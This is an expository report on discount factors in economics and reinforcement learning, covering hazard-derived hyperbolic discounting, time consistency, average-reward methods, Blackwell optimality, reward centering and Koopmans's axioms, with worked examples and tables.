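| 10 | 28% | 3.5% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.007% | 1.0% | 0.18 | 0.003 |

In the lower rows, the agent has learned which world it is in, but the world itself is no safer. Replacing the uncertain hazard with its average of 5.5% would undervalue a reward 100 steps away by a factor of about 50.

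Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that the formula 1/(1+kt) does not keep the total value of an endless stream of rewards finite. The exponential prior allows for hazards so close to zero that the average lifetime is infinite. The total is finite only if a is greater than 1. Someone who discounts only to make the total finite therefore cannot use 1/(1+kt).

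### Weitzman's declining rate

Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Martin Weitzman, the economist who accused Stern of paternalism, obtained the same result in 2001. He used it to argue that the discount rate for public projects should be lower for effects further in the future.

The flood barrier's benefit in 100 years, discussed earlier, is worth about £7,600 today at 5% and £370,000 at 1%. An analyst who thinks each rate equally likely to be correct should average the two values, not the two rates. The average value is about £189,000, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Using the average rate of 3% would give only £52,000. The equivalent single rate is 2.8% over ten years and 1.2% over 400 years. It falls towards 1% over longer periods because the value calculated at 5% contributes almost nothing to the average.

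A declining social rate may reflect uncertainty about future growth or the return on capital. The mathematics is the same as for an unknown hazard rate, but this uncertainty is not about whether the benefits of, say, a flood barrier will arrive. The part of a social rate that reflects extinction risk does fit Sozou's account. If the two ends of Mintz-Woo's range, 0.05% and 0.42% a year, were equally likely, the expected risk would start at 0.235% a year and fall to about 0.06% a year for people who had survived another thousand years.

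### Updating the curve or restarting it

At a single moment, a hyperbolic curve that comes from belief looks the same as one that comes from preference. The agent's behavior over time can help tell them apart.

The agent that faces either a 1% or a 10% hazard can choose between 100 at step 50 and 104 at step 51. At the start, it expects a hazard of 1.1% between those steps if it survives to step 50, so the 104 is worth about 102.9 at step 50 and the agent plans to wait. If it reaches step 50 and treats its own survival as evidence, it still expects a hazard of 1.1% and waits. If it instead restarts the original curve at every step, it expects 5.5% again, values the 104 at 98.3 and takes the 100. An agent that restarts the curve already changes its mind at step 42, when the first reward is eight steps away, even though its plan accounted for surviving that long.

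The updating agent divides the weights of all remaining rewards by the probability of having survived so far. Dividing them all by the same number cannot change which plan is best. Schultheis and colleagues build this division into their value function, which therefore depends on elapsed time as well as the state.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove a general version of Strotz's older result. They allow an agent to use a different list of weights at each age, and call the lists *time-consistent* if the agent never abandons its plan in any environment. This holds exactly when each later list is proportional to the original one for the dates that remain. Strotz's result is the case where the weights depend only on the delay, so that the agent restarts the same curve every day. The weights for delays of 1, 2, 3 and so on must then be proportional to those for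 0, 1, 2 and so on, so each further day must multiply the weight by the same number, which only exponential discounting does.

Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. If the agent cares only about the current step and the next one, it always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, it would stop at the third step and collect 3/4. An agent that foresees its own changes of mind may do better by giving up some reward to commit itself to a plan. Lattimore and Hutter also show that slight changes in the weights, such as rounding errors, cause only slight losses, so small inconsistencies are less of a worry.

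One objection to declining social discount rates is that they lead later governments to undo earlier decisions. This objection applies if officials restart the schedule every year, but not if they keep the discount weights tied to calendar dates or revise them only when they learn something new.

An agent that reverses its plans without new information is not simply responding to an unknown constant hazard in the way Sozou's model predicts. Consistent plans are less telling, because they could come from a belief about risk or from a pure time preference tied to dates.

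Dasgupta and Maskin make this objection with an example about taxes. In February, most people would choose seven hours of paperwork on 1 April over eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches, they are inclined to put it off. Sozou's model explains why someone may be more patient when choosing between distant dates than between near ones, but not why they change their mind about the same choice. Dasgupta and Maskin say the model predicts the opposite, because a task that has not gone away by late March is less likely to do so than it seemed in February. This holds if the options can disappear separately, since seeing both survive is extra evidence of a low hazard and should make the person more patient. If a single event would cancel both, the preference should not change at all, so the model does not produce the reversal in either case.

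Their own explanation is uncertainty about *when* a reward will arrive. A blackbird, for example, can watch either a raspberry bush, worth 100 calories and due to ripen on day 10, or a blackberry bush, worth 135 and due on day 20. Crows may strip either bush, at a rate of 5% a day. Each day before the due date adds three percentage points to the chance of early ripening. At the start the blackberries are worth 71 and the raspberries 66, since the blackberries have many more chances to ripen early. As days pass without either bush ripening, fewer of those chances remain, and shortly after day 5 the raspberries become the better choice. On day 10 they are worth 100 and the blackberries only 92. The bird gains by switching, so this reversal is rational.

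Dasgupta and Maskin think evolution may have turned such calculations into urges. An urge that helps an animal foraging at a typical berry bush can mislead it in a laboratory, where the experimenter fixes the delays. If Dasgupta and Maskin are right, the impatience evolved in response to hazard and uncertain timing. But if the animal still feels the urge when the reward is certain, the discount has become a preference.

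### What mortality leaves unexplained

Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow only because of a hazard must believe there is at least a 9% chance of losing the money overnight. If that were a constant daily risk of death, they would have about 11 days to live on average. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, report that mortality alone predicts discount rates 10 to 100 times lower than those observed in humans and animals. Averaging over unknown death rates changes the shape of the discount curve, but it cannot raise the initial discount rate above the average death rate.

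Broken promises, spoiled food and hungry competitors are also hazards, and over a few days they can be much more likely than death. Tannira and Bettencourt add several mechanisms that are not hazards. Their starting rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster, in percentage terms, than the discount rate. An observer who sees only the choice cannot tell a high discount rate from a reward that grows slowly. Food spoils and money can earn interest, so the same person may appear to discount food more steeply than money without caring any less about the future.

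Volatility has a similar effect on people who dislike risk. It reduces the effective growth rate of a reward by ησ²/2, where σ is the annual volatility and η is their aversion to risk. With η at 2 and σ at 20%, the reduction is four percentage points a year. The reduction is larger for poor people. If people need a minimum income to live, their effective aversion to risk rises steeply as they approach it, and at 10% above the minimum it is 11 times as high as for a rich person with the same η. Someone that close to the minimum may look extremely impatient because waiting could leave them without enough to live on.

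Other mechanisms involve how we measure a reward, or the wait itself. In a growing population, children born later make up a smaller share of the next generation, so biologists add the population's growth rate to the death rate. Waiting also takes time that an animal could spend finding other food. People may dread a coming loss so much that they choose to suffer it early, and milder dread could explain why they tend to discount losses less than gains. A gamble that teaches something useful is worth more to an agent that expects to use the knowledge for a long time.

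A discount can remain when the reward is certain without being pure time preference. A hungry bird might refuse to wait for guaranteed food because it could find more elsewhere, and waiting would mean giving up that chance.

Tannira and Bettencourt show that each mechanism could produce steep discounting, but they do not measure how much each contributes. They call for experiments that vary the growth, volatility and perishability of rewards separately from the hazards. Mortality may matter more over a lifetime than over a few days. In their model of retirement, mortality is the only source of discounting, and the best ages to retire fall between 62 and 67, close to retirement ages in the United States. To get this result, they had to assume a death rate of about 0.7% a year at age 65, below the roughly 1% to 1.6% in life tables.

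### Agents that learn over several horizons

The usual step-by-step updating of values works neatly when every step has the same discount factor. A hyperbolic curve has no such factor. In 2019, Fedus and colleagues got around this by writing the curve as a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1+kt) = ∫ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with γ from 0 to 1 and w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

For a fixed policy, the hyperbolic value of an action is then the same weighted average of its exponential values. Fedus and colleagues used ordinary methods to train a single neural network to estimate the values for a limited set of discount factors, then added them up with the appropriate weights.

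The first experiment used a small environment called Pathworld, where the agent makes a single choice among several paths. Path number i is i² steps long and pays a reward of i at the end. During training there was no hazard and the agent discounted hyperbolically. During testing there was no discount, but the agent faced a hazard rate drawn for each episode from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.05. The hyperbolic value estimates were nearly perfect, with an average squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. A factor of 0.975 picked the right path but gave the wrong values for the others. For example, it gives a reward of 10 after 100 steps a value of 0.8 instead of the correct 1.7.

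This advantage depends on knowing the distribution of hazards. When Fedus and colleagues gave the agent half the true k, its error rose to 0.814, higher than that of the best single discount factor. When they drew the hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the hyperbolic agent's error was only slightly lower than the best single factor's, at 0.235 compared with 0.266.

They then tested their agent on Atari video games, a common test for learning algorithms at the time. It beat Rainbow, then a strong learning program, on 14 of 19 games. To find out why, they built a version that still learned the values for many discount factors but chose its actions using only one. It did about as well. The improvement therefore seems to have come from using the extra discount factors as a training device, not from acting on a hyperbolic discount. Learning several predictions together seems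 to have given the network a better internal description of the game.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) takes this use further by letting the program learn the weights of ten discount factors while it works on a series of tasks. The program adjusts the weights towards an undiscounted target, so they need not represent a belief about a hazard. In small grid worlds, effective horizons of 16 to 32 steps worked best for collecting scattered rewards, and about 128 steps worked best for a task with a distant jackpot. The program usually scored close to the best fixed factor, although in five of the ten runs on the jackpot task it put more weight on factors that did worse on their own.

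Schultheis and colleagues noticed a flaw in the 2019 agent. Its policy depends on the state but not on how long the agent has survived, so it restarts the hyperbolic curve at every step. This does no harm in Pathworld, where the agent makes only one decision, but in a longer task the agent can keep abandoning its plans.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* corrects this by changing the weights as the episode goes on. After t steps, the program multiplies the original weight of each discount factor γ by γᵗ, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The paper presents this as sticking to the goal set at the start. It is also exactly how an agent should update its beliefs if each γ is a possible probability of surviving a step. If 0.99 and 0.90 start with equal weights, 0.99 has more than 99% of the weight after 50 steps.

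The corrected agent beat the restarting one on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. Each result averages only three runs, and training was a fifth of the usual length. Giving the restarting agent the elapsed time did not close the gap. But these games do not draw an unknown hazard for each episode, so the result does not show that the corrected agent had a more accurate belief. It may have done better partly because it became more patient as the game went on.

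### Separating time from risk

The 2026 paper illustrates its case for treating delay and risk separately with a small grid that has six possible destinations. Each pays one of two equally likely amounts, except for one that pays a certain 20, and the more distant ones are not always safer. The paper compares two discount curves and three attitudes to risk, and each combination leads to a different choice:

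| Attitude to risk | Exponential discounting, γ = 0.8 | Hyperbolic discounting, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, at step 3 | 40 or 0, at step 1 |
| Mildly averse | 40 or 10, at step 5 | 70 or 20, at step 9 |
| Strongly averse | a certain 20, at step 7 | 40 or 30, at step 11 |

Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier reward and both risk-averse agents choose a later one. The hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first, which favours the earliest gamble. It then flattens, so an agent that has ruled out the risky early options loses less by waiting longer for a better one.

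Risk aversion breaks the equivalence between an unknown hazard and a hyperbolic preference, just as it does for a constant hazard. With k = 0.05, a reward of 100 after 20 steps has a weight of one half under either interpretation, but a risk-averse agent may accept 40 now if that weight is its probability of receiving the reward.

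## How Sutton and Barto's textbook changes the role of the discount factor

In their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues say that γ can be read as an interest rate, a survival probability or a mathematical trick. They write that the discounted model had attracted so much attention mainly because its mathematics is easier than that of a model with a fixed number of steps. This is a good reason to use γ in the calculations, but it does not show that anyone wants the agent to prefer early rewards.

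In chapter 3 of *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (second edition, 2018), the field's standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make the discount factor γ part of the agent's goal. In chapter 10, they remove it from the goal for a large class of problems and leave it as an optional setting of the learning algorithm.

### Discounting as part of the goal

Sutton and Barto distinguish episodic tasks, which end and restart, from continuing tasks, which go on without end. A game of chess is episodic, while a robot with a long working life faces a continuing task. In an episodic task, the agent can maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards. In a continuing task that sum may be infinite, so it can't be used to rank an agent earning 2 per step above one earning 1.

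In section 3.3, Sutton and Barto introduce discounting, and the agent's aim becomes maximizing the discounted return. They write that γ determines the present value of future rewards. An agent with γ at 0 is "myopic", and it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. This sounds like a description of a preference, but the reason they give for discounting is that it keeps the sum of rewards finite.

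In some of Sutton and Barto's examples, γ affects what the agent is trying to do. In one, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole hinged to it. In a continuing version, the agent gets −1 each time the pole falls and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, any agent that keeps dropping the pole has a total reward of minus infinity, however rarely the pole falls. With discounting, a fall K steps away lowers the total by roughly γᴷ, so the agent does better by delaying it.

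Another example is an exercise in which a robot in a maze gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. The designer uses no discount, and the robot never improves, because escaping after 10 steps and escaping after 1,000 steps both give a total of 1. At γ = 0.99, the quick escape would be worth 0.91 and the slow one 0.00004. The designer could also leave γ at 1 and give the robot −1 for every step, which Sutton and Barto describe as a common choice for mazes. The designer wants a fast escape and has to specify that through either the discount or the reward.

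### Why γ drops out of the average

Section 10.4, "Deprecating the Discounted Setting", concerns continuing tasks with *function approximation*. In these tasks there are too many states for a table, so the agent represents values or policies by a formula with a limited number of parameters, such as a neural network. Such an agent may be unable to tell some states apart. In the extreme case, it sees only a stream of rewards with no beginning or end and no special moments.

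One way to judge a policy from this stream is by its *average reward*, the reward per step over the long run. Another is to compute the discounted return from every step and average those returns, but this gives the average reward multiplied by 1/(1−γ), because each reward counts in many returns. The reward at step 1,000, for example, counts in full in the return that starts just before it, has weight γ in the return that starts one step earlier, γ² in the one before that, and so on. Its weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1−γ), and the same is true of every other reward.

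The proof in the book does the same with states. Fix a policy, and let μ(s) be the share of time that the agent spends in state s over the long run. Let r(s) be the expected next reward in that state, p(s′|s) the probability that the next state is s′, and v(s) the discounted value. The average reward is r̄ = Σ μ(s) r(s), summed over all states. The score J is the average discounted value over the states that the policy visits:

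J = Σₛ μ(s) v(s)

The value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so

J = Σₛ μ(s) [ r(s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s) v(s′) ]

The first part of this is the average reward. In the second part, we can collect the terms that belong to each next state s′:

J = r̄ + γ Σₛ′ [ Σₛ μ(s) p(s′|s) ] v(s′)

The inner bracket is the probability of being in s′ after one more step, if the agent's current state follows the long-run shares. One more step does not change long-run shares, so the bracket equals μ(s′):

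J = r̄ + γ Σₛ′ μ(s′) v(s′)

The remaining sum is J again, so J = r̄ + γJ, and therefore

J = r̄ / (1−γ)

At γ = 0.9, every policy's score is 10 times its average reward, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times. Changing γ therefore multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, which cannot change how the policies rank. Even γ = 0 gives the same ranking, although each value then includes only a single reward.

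Sutton and Barto conclude that γ has no role in defining this kind of problem, though it may still help solve it. In this report's terms, they reclassify γ from a preference to a training device. They write that they noticed the difficulty shortly after publishing the first edition, and that Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) may have been the first to point it out in print.

The proof weights every moment in the agent's life equally. Someone with a pure time preference would object to its first line, because they want to evaluate a policy from where the agent is today, not by averaging over all the states it will ever visit. The proof shows that discounting cancels out if we discount from every date and then treat all dates alike, but it doesn't show that a pure time preference is mistaken.

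### An agent with two loops

Changing γ can change what a learning program does. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper that Sutton co-wrote, gives a small example. An agent at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. This is its only choice, and both paths lead back to the fork.

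Suppose that both loops take five steps. Always going left then earns an average of 0.2 per step, and always going right earns 0.4. (The length of the left loop matters. If it took only two steps, going left would earn 0.5 per step and would be better in the long run.)

Many common algorithms, such as Q-learning, estimate the discounted value of each available action and usually take the action with the highest estimate. At the fork, always going left is worth 1/(1−γ⁵), and always going right is worth 2γ⁴/(1−γ⁵), since the 2 comes four steps later than the 1. The agent therefore goes left when 2γ⁴ is less than 1, or when γ is below about 0.841. This is consistent with Naik's (2024) lecture *Demystifying Discounting*, where the best policy is left at γ = 0 and right at γ = 0.9.

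This seems to contradict the proof, since γ changes the choice even though right always has the higher average. The discounted values at γ = 0.5 show why both are correct:

| Position in the loop | Value if always going left | Value if always going right |
|---|---|---|
| At the fork | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| One step later | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Two steps later | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Three steps later | 0.26 | 1.03 |
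| Four steps later | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.80 |

At the fork, going left is worth eight times as much as going right, but only half as much when values are averaged over the whole loop. Each average equals the corresponding average reward divided by 1 − 0.5, consistent with the proof.

The policy of going left has the higher discounted value from every position, including those on the right-hand loop. The position just before the 2 has a value of 2.06 if the agent keeps going right after collecting it, but 2.52 if the agent goes left from then on. Going left still has the lower average because the two policies spend their time in different places. An agent that keeps going right keeps returning to the positions just before the 2, where values are high, while an agent that switches to the left never returns to them.

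The proof accounts for how each policy changes μ(s), the fraction of time spent in each state, but a program that compares actions in its current state does not. So γ cannot change how policies rank by J, the average of discounted state values weighted by μ(s), but it can change the result of an algorithm that does not maximize J. Sutton and Barto make the same qualification when they write that discounting algorithms with function approximation are not guaranteed to maximize average reward.

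Even when γ is treated as a setting of the algorithm, it can therefore lead to a worse policy. If γ is too low, the agent in the example will go left even with a perfect model and unlimited data. A designer who wants the highest average reward would then have to raise γ.

### Blackwell optimality

At any γ above 0.841, the agent goes right. David Blackwell showed in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a threshold. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if, for every γ between some threshold and 1, no other policy has a higher discounted value in any state. Such a policy also has the highest possible average reward. The topmost of Smallwood's intervals is the range of discount factors above the threshold.

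At the threshold itthere may be a tie. In the two-loop example, left and right are equally good at exactly 0.841, so a program that maximizes discounted value might choose either. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) deals with this by defining a Blackwell discount factor above which *every* optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, and proves that one always exists. Someone who knew this number, or any number certain to be higher, could solve one ordinary discounted problem and get a policy that is also best by average reward.

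The threshold depends on the problem. It is about 0.61 for the bus engine, 0.841 for the two loops and 0.91 for the example with streams of 2, 10 and 11. If both loops took 50 steps, with the 2 still at the end of its loop, the threshold would be 0.986, and with 500 steps it would be 0.9986. With these rewards, the common choice of 0.99 gives the wrong answer when the loops have 70 steps or more. The threshold also rises when the options are nearly equal. With five-step loops and a delayed reward of 1.01 instead of 2, it is 0.9975.

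An agent that hasn't explored the right-hand loop doesn't know its length or reward, so it can't calculate the threshold. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, the threshold is hard to determine even when the whole model is known, and it varies between problems of the same family.

Setting γ very close to 1 would probably put it above the threshold, but learning then becomes slow and often unstable. In a grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of roughly 0.83. Q-learning converged more slowly at higher values and settled on worse policies at lower ones. Naik and colleagues argue that we cannot rely on any fixed γ below 1 because it may fall below the threshold, and that trying to get close enough to 1 makes the algorithms unusable. Their first claim is right if nothing is known about the problem, but a designer who knows that no action in a warehouse has effects beyond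 a few hundred steps can use that knowledge to choose γ.

### Whether discounted learning is an optimization problem

The title of the 2019 paper claims that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimization problem, which is a stronger claim than that γ is hard to choose. An optimization problem needs a set of options and a single number that measures how good each option is. In the usual definition of discounted learning, a policy is optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. This definition compares lists of numbers, one for each state, so one policy may be better than another in some states and worse in others.

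This does no harm if the agent can choose separately in every state, because some policy is then best in all states at once, as Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959. For the bus engine at γ = 0.9, that policy is to keep the engine at low mileage and replace it at high mileage. But suppose the mileage counter is broken, so the manager has to use the same probability of replacing the engine in every period. This is a simple case of function approximation, with one parameter for two states.

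With a 10% chance of replacement per period, the engine is worth 3.60 at low mileage and 2.39 at high mileage. With a 15% chance, it is worth 3.54 and 2.44. Neither policy is better in both states, and no other probability beats all the alternatives in both, so the usual definition doesn't determine which policy the manager should choose. Naik and colleagues conclude that the "best representable policy" is not well-defined, and therefore that discounting is incompatible with function approximation in continuing tasks.

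An obvious reply is to specify the engine's starting mileage. If the engine always starts new, the manager can maximize its value at low mileage, and the best probability is 9%. If the starting mileage varies, the manager can weight the values at low and high mileage by how often the engine starts at each. Either choice gives one number per policy, so this is an ordinary optimization problem. The paper's title is therefore wrong if taken literally, although its abstract limits the claim to the "usual formulation". Many programs optimize this way, and Dewanto and Gallagher give this objective for the discounted form of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly.

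Naik and colleagues consider this reply and reject it. They argue that it gives too much importance to the beginning of an agent's life, when the agent may live for a very long time and never return to where it started. The broken mileage counter shows how much this can matter. These are the best probabilities of replacing the engine:

| What the manager maximizes | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
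| Discounted value of a low-mileage engine | 9% | 17% |
| Discounted value of a high-mileage engine | 15% | 18% |
| Average reward | 18% | 18% |

A manager who used the 9% policy for decades would earn about 6% less per period than one who used the 18% policy, because of the mileage on the first day. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) likewise calls sensitivity to the starting state undesirable in continuing tasks.

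The difference shrinks as γ rises but never disappears in this example, because the best probability for a low-mileage start moves smoothly towards the average-reward answer and reaches it only in the limit. Blackwell's threshold exists when the agent can choose its action separately in each state, which the manager can't do because the counter is broken.

The manager's reason for discounting determines whether the dependence on the start is a fault. If the company's owner really cares 10% less about money for each period of delay, today is a special date and the engine's current mileage should matter. The 9% policy is then correct for a new engine, and maximizing the average reward would be a mistake. The same is true if the company has a 10% chance of closing in each period, since the task then does have an end. But if someone chose 0.9 only to keep the sum finite, the 9% is an accident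 of that choice. The argument counts only against this last use of γ, not against discounting for a time preference or a real hazard. It also doesn't address the separate attempts to derive discounting from axioms of rational choice.

### Learning without a discount factor

Programs can also maximize average reward directly. They keep an estimate of the average and subtract it from each reward before adding the rewards up. For a given policy, the *differential value* of a state is

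(R₁ − r̄) + (R₂ − r̄) + (R₃ − r̄) + …

in expectation. It shows how much more the agent will collect from that state than from a typical one. The differences cancel out in the long run, so the sum usually stays finite without any γ. (In a strict cycle, the running total keeps going round and one takes its mean.)

Anton Schwartz published the first learning algorithm of this type, R-learning, in 1993. Andreadis and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutorial 7, Week 8*, explain it with Schwartz's example of an agent that can go to a nearby printer for a reward or to a distant mail room for a larger one. Q-learning chooses the printer if γ is low, and takes a long time to learn that the mail room is better if γ is high. R-learning can find the better choice quickly, though they warn that this may depend on the other settings.

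Sutton and Barto's example is a queue of customers for ten servers. The customers offer to pay 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the program must accept or reject whoever is at the front. Each busy server has a 6% chance of becoming free at each step, so accepting a customer who pays 1 may mean turning away one who would have paid 8. After two million steps, the program had learned to turn away low-paying customers when few servers were free, and estimated its average reward at about 2.31 per step.

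Kaelbling and colleagues note that one weakness of average reward is that it is unaffected by rewards earned only at the beginning. A policy that earns 100 on the first step and 1 per step afterwards has the same long-run average as one that earns 1 throughout. They describe a stricter standard, *bias optimality*, under which the extra early reward breaks such ties. Blackwell optimality breaks them too, so a policy can have the highest average without being Blackwell optimal.

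Episodic tasks are a more serious case. Programmers often model the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever and receives no reward. If every policy ends up there, every policy has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest modelling the restart instead, so that the end of one episode leads to the beginning of the next. In two test tasks, a program that maximized average reward this way reached the same performance sooner than one that maximized total reward per episode.

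They take this as a sign that the conversion is sound, but it can change the goal. Suppose that one policy earns 10 in an episode of 10 steps and another earns 15 in an episode of 20. The second earns the higher total, but if a new episode starts whenever one ends, the first earns more per step (1 rather than 0.75). In a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and the agent only has to reach the target, the fastest route is best by both measures, so the difference can't be seen there.

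Discounted methods also work whatever the structure of the problem, while the simpler average-reward methods assume that a policy's long-run average reward is the same from every starting state. This assumption fails for a robot that may fall into either of two pits, one of which gives more reward than the other. Average-reward methods also lack the contraction property, so the basic method of repeated updates may not converge, although subtracting a reference value at each round can fix this. Dewanto and Gallagher still think average-reward methods are worthwhile, partly because researchers usually judge the finished program by its undiscounted reward.

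Naik and colleagues are right that average reward always determines which of two policies is better, but a program may still fail to find the best one. With a table of values, improving the action in one state can never make the policy worse overall. Function approximation removes this guarantee. Sutton and Barto call its loss the root cause of the problems with discounting in that setting, but they admit that the guarantee is also lost with average reward and episodic totals.

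### Subtracting the average and keeping γ

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. It describes the discount factor as "not part of the problem but an algorithm parameter". The goal is to maximize average reward, and the program uses discounted values to do so. The paper proposes subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward and leaving the rest of a discounted algorithm mostly unchanged.

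This helps because most of a discounted value can be a large constant that has nothing to do with the choice at hand. By a result in Blackwell's 1962 paper,

v(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + differential value of s + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

The first term is the same for every state. Naik and colleagues illustrate this with a process that cycles through states A, B and C and pays 3 on the way from A to B, so that its average reward is 1:

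| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.9 | 1.07 | −1.03 | −0.04 |
| Centered value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, a 2% error in the ordinary values is as large as the difference between A and B. A program that starts with estimates of zero also has to learn the constant of 100 separately for each state. After centering, the values are small and hardly change with γ, so a program could adjust γ while it learns.

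The first experiment used a row of seven states, with rewards only at the two ends. The program had to predict the value of moving left or right at random. Over 50 runs, the error fell much faster with centering, and the advantage was greater at γ = 0.99 than at 0.9. The final error was slightly higher with centering because the estimate of the average reward kept changing.

The simple version works less well if the program learns about one policy while following another, because it subtracts the wrong average. In one test, the correct average was 0.25, but the program followed a policy that earned about 0.5. Its error fell as its estimate of the average passed 0.25, rose sharply, and then fell again as the values adjusted to the wrong average. Naik and colleagues reduced this problem by updating the average from errors in the predicted values instead of from the rewards alone.

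On the queue of customers, Q-learning with centering performed no worse as γ approached 1, and its lead over ordinary Q-learning grew. Centering also protects against adding a constant to every reward. In a continuing task, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but at γ = 0.99 it adds 100 to every value. Such shifts made ordinary methods perform much worse but didn't affect the centered ones.

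Centering makes a γ above Blackwell's threshold easier to use, which removes one of the two obstacles that the 2019 paper described, but the threshold is still unknown. Centering does not correct a γ that is too low. It subtracts the same amount from the value of every action, so at γ = 0.5 the agent at the fork would still go left.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) has a similar division of roles. It tests well-known discounted algorithms, some with reward centering, but openly evaluates them by a different standard, average reward. The paper's justification is that the two objectives agree when γ is close enough to 1, so the result depends partly on whether γ was close enough.

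### How recent teaching texts describe γ

Newer teaching material doesn't always distinguish these roles. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists γ in the definition of the problem, next to the states, actions and rewards. It then says that the choice of γ often depends on the problem and that people commonly set it close to 1 to make sure the agent considers future rewards. But if γ were part of the goal, an agent with a low γ would be right to neglect future rewards, and there would be no need to set γ high to prevent that.

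*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also includes γ among the basic elements of a problem. It says that γ gives the present value of future rewards, keeps an infinite sum bounded, and helps in practice to balance rewards. The 1996 survey mixes much the same interpretations, but also includes the probability of survival. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) is clearer because it presents three interpretations separately. In the third, γ is simply a tool for reducing the variance of the learning method.

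Andreadis and Herrmann ask their students whether γ is part of the problem or a setting for training, and answer "arguably, both". They point out that Bellman's original 1957 definition has no γ, while some later definitions include it. They also mention research in which a shorter horizon during training gave better policies. Their reason for including γ in the problem is that the states, actions and rewards alone do not fully determine which policy is best.

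The designer does have to say how rewards at different times combine into a single score, but γ isn't the only way to do this. The score could be the average reward per step, the plain total over an episode, or a discounted sum from a stated starting point. γ is part of the problem's definition if the designer chooses the discounted sum because early rewards matter more. If the designer would be just as happy with the average, γ is a setting of the program, like the learning rate.

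## Axioms that make discounting part of the goal

The best argument that a discount factor can be part of the goal itself comes from *representation theorems*. Such a theorem proves that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions, called axioms, chooses as if they were maximizing a particular formula, even if they don't know the formula or calculate anything. According to *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019), these results help us understand which patterns of behavior underlie a utility formula.

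These results follow the pattern of a theorem about choices between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. If someone's choices meet four axioms, we can give every outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. For example, if someone is indifferent between a banana and an even chance of an apple or chocolate, the banana's utility must be halfway between the other two. The choices determine the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

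### Koopmans's theorem

The economist Tjalling Koopmans applied the same method to time. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered programs of consumption for an endless future, and claimed that a few simple postulates logically imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programs. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version, without the original's accidental implication that utility has an upper limit. Apart from technical conditions, it has three axioms:

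- *Stationarity.* If two programs begin with the same consumption, removing that first period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which program is better.
- *Initial-tradeoff independence.* A choice between programs that differ only today and tomorrow doesn't depend on what comes afterwards.
- *Sensitivity.* What happens in the first period at least sometimes matters.

By stationarity, once today's consumption is fixed, the value of a program depends only on the value of the rest. Independence then allows us to add the two parts:

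W(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = u(x₁) + γ W(x₂, x₃, …)

Applying this repeatedly to the rest of the program gives u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ⋯, which is constant discounting.

The axioms require γ to be below 1. A program that gives the same consumption c in every period has a value W that satisfies W = u(c) + γW. If γ were 1, u(c) would have to be zero for every c, so the first period would never matter, which violates sensitivity. If γ were above 1, W would be −u(c)/(γ−1), so consumption that is better for one period would be worse if repeated forever, which the other conditions rule out.

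Every program here is certain and fully known to the chooser, so there is no hazard to allow for and nothing left to learn. A discount that appears in these choices would therefore pass both of our tests. The discount factor is also unique, so someone with a γ of 0.9 must make at least one choice differently from someone with a γ of 0.99. This is the strongest case that a discount factor can be a genuine preference.

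The axioms exclude some ordinary preferences. Someone who likes variety may prefer a three-day menu of fish, vegetables, and fish to one of vegetables, fish, and vegetables. Stationarity requires them to keep this preference if both menus begin with an extra day of fish, even though the first would then have fish two days in a row.

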